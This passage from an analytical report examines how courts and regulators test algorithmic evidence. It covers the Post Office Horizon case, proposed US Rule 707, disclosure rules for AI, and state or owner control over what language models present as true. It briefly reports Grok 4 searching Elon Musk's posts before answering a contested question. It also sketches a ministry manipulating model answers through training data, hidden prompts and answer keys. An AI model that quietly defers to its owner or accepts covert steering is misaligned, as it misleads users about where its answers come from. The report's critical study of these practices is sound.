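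The claim that Horizon was reliable was falsifiable in Popper's sense, and Fujitsu's records contained evidence against it. But the Post Office treated almost anything that happened in a branch as compatible with the claim, taking shortfalls as signs of theft and complaints about the software as thieves' excuses. The legal presumption that computers work correctly allowed prosecutors to use this reasoning in court without first testing the software.

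Even if the software had been very reliable, its reliability would have been weak evidence that any particular shortfall was real, because the prosecution had selected cases in which the accounts looked wrong. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit weekly accounts, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 50, about half of all shortfalls are false, although the software handles 99.99% of accounts correctly.

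The records came out through a civil case brought by 555 claimants. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall as a real loss and leaving defendants to prove otherwise. Courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and Parliament quashed hundreds of the remaining convictions in 2024.

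In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. One option was to bring back something like section 69. The usual objection is that defendants could delay criminal trials, which now depend on huge amounts of digital material, by demanding proof that every phone and breath-testing device was working. The ministry therefore suggested limiting any change to evidence that software generates and excluding material that a device merely records or captures, such as text messages and photographs, though this distinction is hard to apply when a phone uses AI to sharpen its pictures.

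Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed a narrower rule in late 2024. Computer evidence would remain admissible if nobody challenged it, but after a reasonable challenge the court would have to be satisfied that the system was reliable. Most text messages would therefore not need proof of reliability, although a defendant might still need technical help to make the challenge.

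A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, suggested a procedure in two stages. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose known errors, audits and records of how it managed faults. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. This looks like the best option because it gives defendants the material they need for a challenge. But it relies on honest disclosure, and the Post Office failed to disclose evidence that might have helped the defence even though it already had a legal duty to do so.

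The consultation closed in April 2025 with the presumption still in place.

### Daubert and Rule 702

American federal courts take nearly the opposite approach, requiring the party that offers expert evidence to show that it is reliable. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects, and lower courts had rejected their experts' methods because scientists did not generally accept those methods.

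The Supreme Court replaced general acceptance with a broader inquiry. A judge should consider:

- whether the theory or technique can be tested, and whether anyone has tested it
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

The court cited Popper in support of testability, but went further than his criterion by also asking whether anyone had carried out the test. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with this part of the opinion, said he didn't know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on falsifiability, and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either.

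A judge can give the factors different weights in different cases and does not have to treat them as a checklist. The error rate is probably the most useful factor for a risk score or a face-matching program, provided it was measured on people and in conditions like those in the case.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since 2023, the rule has stated that the party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets these conditions.

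Rule 702 governs witnesses who testify as experts, so a judge can use it to examine AI that an expert relies on. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a police officer runs a photograph through face-matching software and reports the result without knowing how the program works.

### Proposed Rule 707

The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to close this gap. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, its chair, Furman (2025), recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The rule would have applied Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. It would have exempted "simple scientific instruments".

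The committee received 59 written comments by February 2026. According to the minutes in Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, three were in full support, 27 were in support subject to changes and 27 were opposed. Many people found "machine-generated" too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes, and "simple scientific instruments" too vague.

Some opponents feared that the rule would bring more unreliable evidence into trials, even though it was meant to control such evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule's wording would probably have this effect. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor whose advice influenced the draft, replied that courts could already admit AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her argument is the stronger one if judges are admitting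 AI evidence without testing its reliability, but people disagreed about how often that happens.

One submission in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026) reported a search of case law that found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions as evidence without an expert. The Department of Justice regarded the problem as hypothetical and preferred no rule, but federal public defenders told the committee that they were already seeing such evidence. A search of published decisions could easily miss it, because many criminal cases end in a guilty plea and many rulings on evidence never appear in a written opinion.

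Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, said software that simply copies a phone's contents may need no expert. But if investigators then use an AI tool to infer who the owner's key contacts are, she said, the court should examine the tool's inferences as it would an analyst's.

In May 2026 the committee considered three revised versions. One required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable before the court admitted its output. Another also required an expert at trial, where the other side could cross-examine them. Members preferred a version under which a party would "ordinarily" need an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

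The preferred draft also replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required reasonable notice to the other side. It exempted facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

An accompanying note lists questions for judges, including whether the training data represented the population involved in the case, whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone could reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find its method unproven. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. The draft therefore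 accepts a good track record in place of an explanation, but only if the other side can examine the evidence for it.

The draft also leaves a gap for cases like Horizon, because it defines AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which may not include ordinary accounting software. A shortfall in a branch's accounts looks more like a business record than an expert's opinion, so the original version might not have covered it either.

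The committee decided not to seek another round of public comment until it had heard from technical experts and practising lawyers. The report for the June meeting of its parent body, the Standing Committee, therefore listed Rule 707 for information, not approval. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee planned to use an October symposium to consider whether Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on AI forgeries were needed. The symposium met in Boston on October 15. It began with a panel on forgeries, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the judiciary's work on AI rules as stuck, with lawyers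 and judges protesting. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027.

### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in a forthcoming article. In the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he argues that American evidence rules mostly work well for AI, because experts already have to show that the tools they rely on are reliable and courts can deal with forgeries. But he finds a gap in the rules for other witnesses, since none squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

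Bellin would treat AI statements as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so a chatbot's answer doesn't currently count as hearsay.

If the definition included AI, a judge could exclude the officer's testimony without holding a hearing on how ChatGPT works. Experts could still use AI, because Rule 703 lets them rely on inadmissible hearsay if others in their field reasonably would. Rule 702 would still apply to their conclusions.

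The committee considered hearsay a poor fit for AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That objection isn't decisive, because courts often exclude a dead person's statements for the same reason.

The exceptions to the hearsay rule could cause more trouble. Under one of them, courts generally admit a company's routine business records unless the opposing party shows that they are untrustworthy. If that exception covered the risk scores or fraud alerts that a company's software produced every day, a person accused because of them would have to prove that the software was unreliable, much as sub-postmasters had to under the English presumption. Any hearsay rule for AI would need to prevent this.

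### Trade secrets

A right to challenge a system does little good if its owner can keep the necessary evidence secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, who received a six-year prison sentence after pleading guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS treated its weighting of different factors as a trade secret.

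Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the scores' accuracy. The court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the scores' inputs because they came from public records and his own answers. He could look for what Freiesleben and colleagues call incorrect data about himself, but he couldn't find out whether the tool weighted that data sensibly or whether an equally accurate tool would have called him low-risk.

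The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons for the sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges that the weights were secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority defendants.

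These warnings were accurate, but they applied equally to every defendant. Like the general error warning in the earlier example of scan-reading software, they didn't help a judge tell which scores were wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. Rule 707 would not solve this problem, even in federal courts, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't apply at sentencing.

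A New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant more access in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a suspect. Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code, about 170,000 lines. The company offered a supervised inspection under strict conditions, including a $1 million penalty for breaching confidentiality.

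The appeals court ordered disclosure of the code and related documents under a protective order, so that Pickett's experts could examine the program without exposing it to competitors. It held that the experts needed independent access to challenge the program's reliability before the trial judge decided whether to admit its results. The company's commercial interest justified restricting access to the code, but not withholding it from the defence.

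Similar programs had contained errors. In Australia, a coding fault in the DNA program STRmix affected results in about 60 cases. A defence expert who examined the code of New York City's own program in 2016 found that it discarded some data in a way not described in its published validation. Judge Valerie Caproni, who ordered the disclosure of that code, now sits on the committee considering Rule 707.

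A defence expert would learn less from the source code of a modern face-matching program, because most of the program's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from training data. The expert would need to run the same version of the program on photographs of known people, taken under conditions like those in the case, and count the false matches.

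## What transparency rules require and what disclosure achieves

A defence expert who wants to test a face-matching program has to ask a court for access in each case. Transparency rules are meant to make developers or public bodies release information before any dispute begins. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, from effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. An organisation can conceal something by publishing so much that nobody can find it.

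Anyone who wants to prove a decision support system wrong needs to know exactly what it predicts and how often it is supposed to be right. They also need access to the system, or a record of its past outputs and what happened afterwards. Most current rules require a description of the system and some require an error rate, but few let outsiders test it.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the requirements in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as deciding on welfare benefits, scoring credit applicants or assessing whether someone will reoffend. They also include many systems in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

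The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to give instructions to every organisation that deploys it. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs. A benefits agency could use those logs to compare past predictions with outcomes and check whether the stated accuracy holds.

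Claimants have no right to the instructions that Article 13 requires. Some of the most useful items in them are conditional. For example, the supplier has to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The article doesn't mention calibration or a range around the accuracy figure.

Accuracy alone means little when the outcome is rare. In the study of Epic's second model, software that never raised a sepsis alarm would have been correct for 96.7% of the visits. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. A regulator could object that overall accuracy is the wrong measure for sepsis, but only after a hospital noticed the problem.

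Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, although the trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan suggests that this awareness offers limited protection.

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The delay gives companies more time to prepare for technical standards, many of which are still unfinished.

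Article 86 offers an affected person more than any other part of the Act. They can demand an explanation if an organisation uses an Annex III system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (RGPD, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*), but it doesn't have to give an error rate.

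The start date of this right is less clear. The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. If that argument fails, the organisation has to explain a system whose supplier does not yet have to provide the instructions required by Article 13.

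The right to an explanation under Article 86 is also narrow. It doesn't cover a medical device unless the device's use also appears in Annex III, as emergency triage does. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, adds that Article 86 matters only when a person has no right to an explanation under European data protection law. Because the data protection right mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, Article 86 should matter most when an official makes the final decision using an AI system's score.

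*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The wording of Article 86 doesn't guarantee this. An agency might well satisfy the article with a letter stating that software gave a claimant a high risk score and that an official considered the score along with two missed appointments. The claimant could dispute the appointments but would have no way to test the score.

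### Model cards in American health care

Since January 2025, a federal rule, HTI-1, has required developers of certified medical records software to supply 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool they offer with it, such as a sepsis alert. People in the industry call this set of attributes a model card. Certification is voluntary, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

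Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the card covers, including who built the tool and who paid for it, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label in a letter defending the requirement.

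If a model card for Epic's first sepsis model had described the training data properly, a careful reader at a hospital could have seen that the model learned from billing codes. But the card would have given Epic's own performance figure, which was much higher than the one researchers found at Michigan. Under HTI-1, developers had to report results on data from outside sources, or mark that item as unavailable if they had none. From an item marked unavailable, hospitals could at least have learned that nobody had tested the model on outside data.

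The same federal office, known as ONC, proposed removing the requirement in December 2025. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. A large majority of public comments on the model cards opposed their removal, but the office removed the requirement in a final rule, HTI-5, on October 26, 2026.

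ONC did retreat on other parts of its proposal, cutting 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed to cut. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that developers of certified software will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date, or manage the risks of their predictive tools under the certification programme. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's main effective date as December 28, 2026.

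After that, a hospital that wants this information will have to demand it in its contract. A large health system can probably do so, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power with a national supplier. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools in medical records also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices.

### The FDA's credibility framework

In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance with seven steps for drug companies that use AI models as evidence. The company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it, assesses the risk, plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

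Risk here depends on how much the model influences the decision relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug being tested in a trial has a life-threatening side effect, and a model predicts which participants are at low risk of it. Those participants go home after their dose instead of spending a day under observation in hospital. The model alone determines who goes home, and an error could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could also do serious harm, but the company measures a sample of vials separately before releasing a batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is lower.

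A higher risk calls for stronger evidence. If the evidence is too weak, the company can collect more data, change the model, add other safeguards, or give the model less influence over the decision.

The FDA's guidance comes closer than a model card to meeting Popper's demand that the conditions for refuting a claim be set in advance, because it encourages companies to discuss their test plan with the agency before carrying it out. A reviewer can then compare the results with a standard that the company set before it knew them. The public usually can't make this comparison, because much of a drug application is confidential. The guidance is also non-binding, and it covers evidence about drugs, not the scores that AI systems show to staff on a hospital ward.

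### The UK's algorithmic records

Under the British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body publishes a plain-language description of a tool, followed by technical details that include the data, the model's performance, the role of human reviewers and how people can appeal. The standard dates from 2021 and became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly.

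By January 2025, there were only 33 records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that such slow progress put public trust at risk. Departments can leave out information for reasons such as national security, and most local councils, police forces and hospitals don't have to publish records. Departments also choose how to measure their tools' performance, and outsiders have no right to test the results. The requirement is government policy, not a statute, so there is no fine for ignoring it.

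Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit. Some of the most important evidence about this system came out through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity obtained an internal analysis, which found that the software selected people of some ages and nationalities disproportionately. The Guardian reported the analysis in December 2024. The released version didn't reveal which ages and nationalities were most affected, so claimants couldn't tell whether the finding applied to them.

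### Telling patients and courts

Patients often don't know that AI has influenced their diagnosis. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a patient hears from a trusted doctor that a scan shows no tumour, and learns weeks later that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. Informed consent law in many American states already requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Rodriguez argues that this should include AI's role once it meaningfully contributes to the diagnosis or the choice of treatment. Courts already take a similar view when one surgeon replaces another or a trainee takes part.

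Rodriguez's rule would be fairly easy for doctors to follow, because it would neither require an explanation of how the software works nor give patients a right to refuse it. But a patient who is told only that AI helped to read a scan doesn't learn how often the AI's all-clears are wrong. A patient who heard that two in every 1,000 were wrong, or that nobody at the hospital had counted, would have a better basis for asking for a second opinion.

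Telling patients that AI wrote a message may slightly reduce their goodwill toward a hospital. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier et al., 2025) found that people were slightly less satisfied with a reply to a medical question when told that AI had written it. More than three quarters were still satisfied, so concern about patients' reactions is a poor reason not to tell them.

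The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended in autumn 2026 that expert witnesses declare when they have used AI to produce or inform a significant part of a report. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, told experts to start making these declarations immediately. She said the main risk was that experts would let software form their opinions and lose their independent judgement.

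In a recent family case, *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), a social worker giving expert evidence had used Microsoft Copilot when assessing a child's parents and the relatives who might take the child in. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the evidence and could not give that evidence much weight.

The proposed declaration would cover the method and confirm that AI was suitable for the task, but it would name the tool only in exceptional cases. That seems a mistake, because without the name and version, the other side can't run the same material through the same software to see if it reaches the same conclusion. They can still cross-examine the expert, which most people affected by AI can't do. American rules on admissibility, discussed in the previous section, would go further by requiring proof that the method is reliable.

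### How the duties compare

| Duty | Who receives the information | Must it state error rates and uncertainty? | Can outsiders test the system? | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Organisations using the system | Accuracy, but no explicit duty to give a range | No, though regulators can | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | No | No | Mostly left to national law |
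| HTI-1 model cards (until December 28, 2026) | Hospitals and clinicians | Performance, but outside tests could be marked unavailable | No | Possible loss of certification |
| FDA framework (draft) | The FDA | Yes, in proportion to risk | Usually only the FDA can check | The FDA may reject the evidence |
| UK recording standard | The public | Performance, by a measure the department chooses | No | No legal penalty |
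| Expert's declaration (proposed) | The court and the other side | No | They can question the expert | The evidence may lose weight |

### Whether organisations comply

Rules that let organisations decide whether they are covered can produce little disclosure, as in New York City. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish an independent audit of whether the tools favour some groups over others. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

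This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. The rule covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and an employer can decide that its own software does neither. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that doesn't use such a tool from one that uses it and hides the fact. A better rule would make every large employer state whether it uses these tools, because a former employee or a regulator could expose a false statement.

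The documents that companies publish often leave out what a tester would need. Lu and colleagues (2022) compared Epic's documentation for 12 of its prediction models with 15 sets of reporting guidelines. The typical document contained 39% of the requested items. That study predates HTI-1, and no comparable study has measured how much the model cards improved documentation before ONC decided to drop them.

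The ONC's argument that the cards had not proved useful is weaker than it seems, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when the office proposed removing it. That was very little time to find out whether it had prevented any bad purchases.

### What changes when information comes out

The best evidence that disclosure can improve AI comes from outsiders who published test results. *Gender Shades* (2018) measured how often face-analysis software from three companies misjudged people's sex. IBM's software was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had released new versions, and IBM's error rate had fallen to 17.0%. The other two companies' error rates for the same group fell by 19 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the first study had not included, was wrong about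 31.4% of darker-skinned women in the second.

Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier result for Amazon, so they couldn't show how much its software would have improved anyway. But the speed of the changes suggests publicity mattered. The companies couldn't dismiss the problem as a matter of opinion, because anyone with the same photographs could repeat the test.

Explaining how a system works has been less effective. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite experiments in which people made no better decisions with easily understood models than with opaque ones.

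Records of a system's decisions can also reveal problems. In 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a pilot in six states called WISeR, in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six suppliers in the first three months, for problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Medicare hadn't made these demands public, and the group had to sue to get the records.

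According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests they reviewed. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong about all of these, because it should pass doubtful cases to a person. But outsiders can use the figures to investigate specific questions, such as whether the 16% of requests that clinicians refused were really unjustified.

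Nonalgorithmic presents the pilot as evidence for model cards, since a card shows who paid for a tool, and Medicare pays the pilot's suppliers partly out of the savings from denials. But HTI-1 applied to software in medical records, not to these suppliers, and no card would have shown how often clinicians disagreed with the AI. Hospitals should track those disagreements themselves, including which alerts their staff overrode and what happened to the patients.

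### Objections to disclosure

ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, which is plausible given how few readers of the intelligence reports clicked on a link. The cards were also meant for other readers, and some public commenters pointed out that they mainly serve the people who buy software for a hospital and check its safety.

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. A model card is most useful to hospitals that can't run such checks, but those hospitals may also lack staff who can judge the card's quality.

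Disclosure also costs money. The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion in total, or about $108 million a year, but that figure covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI. Developers that test their models properly should already have most of the information on a model card, so publishing it should add only a modest cost. If a developer finds it very expensive to state how well its sepsis alert works, hospitals have reason to doubt that the developer knows how well it works.

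Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The European Court of Justice considered this objection in 2025, after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claimed that something was secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

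This seems a sensible way to protect a formula without letting its owner decide what is secret. But knowing what would have changed the result wouldn't tell her whether it was right. Error rates would be more useful to her, and a competitor couldn't rebuild the model from them.

Governments worry that disclosure will help people game a system. If an agency announced that it investigated every request for more than £900, fraudsters would ask for slightly less. This is a good reason to keep some thresholds and variables secret. It is a much weaker reason to hide how often the software wrongly flags honest people, or which groups it flags most, since people can't change their age to avoid an investigation.

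Companies can also mislead through selective disclosure. A supplier that has tested its software at ten hospitals could report only the three best results. The remedy is to register each test before it begins, as researchers do with clinical trials, so that people can see when a result is missing.

The last objection is that disclosure can protect the company more than the patient. Once the instructions state that a sepsis alert is unreliable for pregnant women, the supplier can blame the hospital for using it on a pregnant patient, and the hospital can blame the doctor. An experiment on human advisers suggests that disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they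 had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

Software suppliers may not react as those advisers did, but they have a similar incentive, because a warning costs less than fixing the model and moves some of the legal risk to the customer. A hospital could counter this by writing a guarantee of the stated error rate into its contract, with a refund or a right to cancel if the software does worse on the hospital's own patients. The supplier would then lose money if the figure was wrong, and the hospital would have a reason to check it.

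## Who controls what a system treats as true

A supplier's guarantee of its error rate is worth little if the supplier also decides which answers count as errors. With a sepsis alert, patient outcomes limit how far the supplier can misstate that rate. A language model that answers questions about medicine, history or politics often has no such check. Under authority-driven control, a government, owner or institution decides what a system presents as true, without a test that could contradict the decision.

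Suppose a health ministry wants every chatbot to describe a drug as safe in pregnancy, whatever the studies find. It could intervene at six points:

| Point of control | What the ministry could do | How outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Remove studies that found harm | Compare the model with others trained on different data |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen answers) | Reward the approved answer | Compare versions from before and after, if both are public |
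| Hidden instructions (the system prompt, which the company adds to each conversation) | Order the model to ignore certain journals | Obtain the instructions |
| Ranking of sources | Put its own web page first in every search | Read the search log |
| Choice of benchmarks | Mark the approved answer as correct | Read the test's answer key |
| Publication of test results | Forbid testers to report failures | Often they can't |

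Developers also use most of these methods for good reasons. Fine-tuning teaches models to refuse to help build bombs, and a hospital may sensibly rank its prescribing guidelines above a blog. Deferring to experts is often rational. The ministry's control is objectionable because no study could lead the ministry to change the answer.

### China's rules for generative AI

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. The same rules require developers to make outputs more accurate. These duties conflict when someone asks how many people the army killed in Beijing in June 1989.

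A technical standard issued in February 2024 set numerical thresholds for the rules. Developers should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. They must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The test has clear criteria for failure, but it measures whether the model follows the rules, so a model can pass while giving false answers.

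The Chinese government argues that each country may apply its own laws and values to AI, and that machine-made rumours threaten public order. Its rules exempt systems that a company or laboratory doesn't offer to the public. Defenders of the rules can point out that democracies also restrict some speech, as Germany does with Holocaust denial. But historians established the facts of the Holocaust with free access to the records, while the Chinese state keeps its records of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown closed.

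The rules appear to have large effects. When Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked a range of models 145 questions about Chinese politics, DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%.

Refusals can have other causes, though. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that two Russian models refused very often in Russian, but that the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Some refusals came from models that didn't recognise the person.

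*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tries to separate political censorship from general caution by comparing how often four Chinese and four American models refuse harmful political requests and non-political ones of similar severity. Suppose the Chinese models refused 50% of the political requests and 30% of the others, while the American models refused 35% and 30%. The gap would be 20 points for the Chinese models and 5 for the American ones. General caution would not explain the 15-point difference, so that would be the specifically political effect. With only eight models, there are just 70 ways to divide them into two groups of four, so even the most extreme result possible would arise by chance one time in 70.

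Outsiders can sometimes undo this kind of control. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and in 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained the model to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Perplexity had to decide what the right answers were, so users of the retrained model were relying on a different authority, although they could now compare the two models' answers.

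### "Truth-seeking" AI in the US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that restricts which language models federal agencies may buy, based on two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

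The order's best example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. These were plain factual errors, and the order blames them on training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The order leaves the private market largely alone. It says the government should hesitate to regulate what models do there but need not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

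But the order also names one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts DEI includes. Whether employers treat identical applicants differently because of race is an empirical question, which researchers study by sending out matched CVs. A model that accurately reported their findings would satisfy the first principle, but a hostile official could accuse it of violating the second.

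The implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is milder. It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the phrase that gives DEI as an example of dogma. Agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guidance, and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. The last item could reveal the influence of China's rules, but the guidance has no matching item for changes made to please the US government.

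A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract, and the order makes it pay for removing the model. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a procurement document in May. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The guidance does not state what score a model must reach. An agency could therefore decide that a model is biased after seeing an answer it dislikes, and a cautious supplier might adjust its model to suit whoever is in office. The guidance mentions a fairer method, testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, an agency could ask for speeches for and against the same policy and compare how often the model refuses. If the agency published the prompts and the pass mark in advance, a supplier's claim of neutrality would be falsifiable.

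### Grok and its owner's opinions

An owner may influence a model's answers without giving any instruction. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations concerned his views.

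The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt (Willison 2025, *Grok*). He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own past statements instead and replied "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it compared the arguments on both sides at length.

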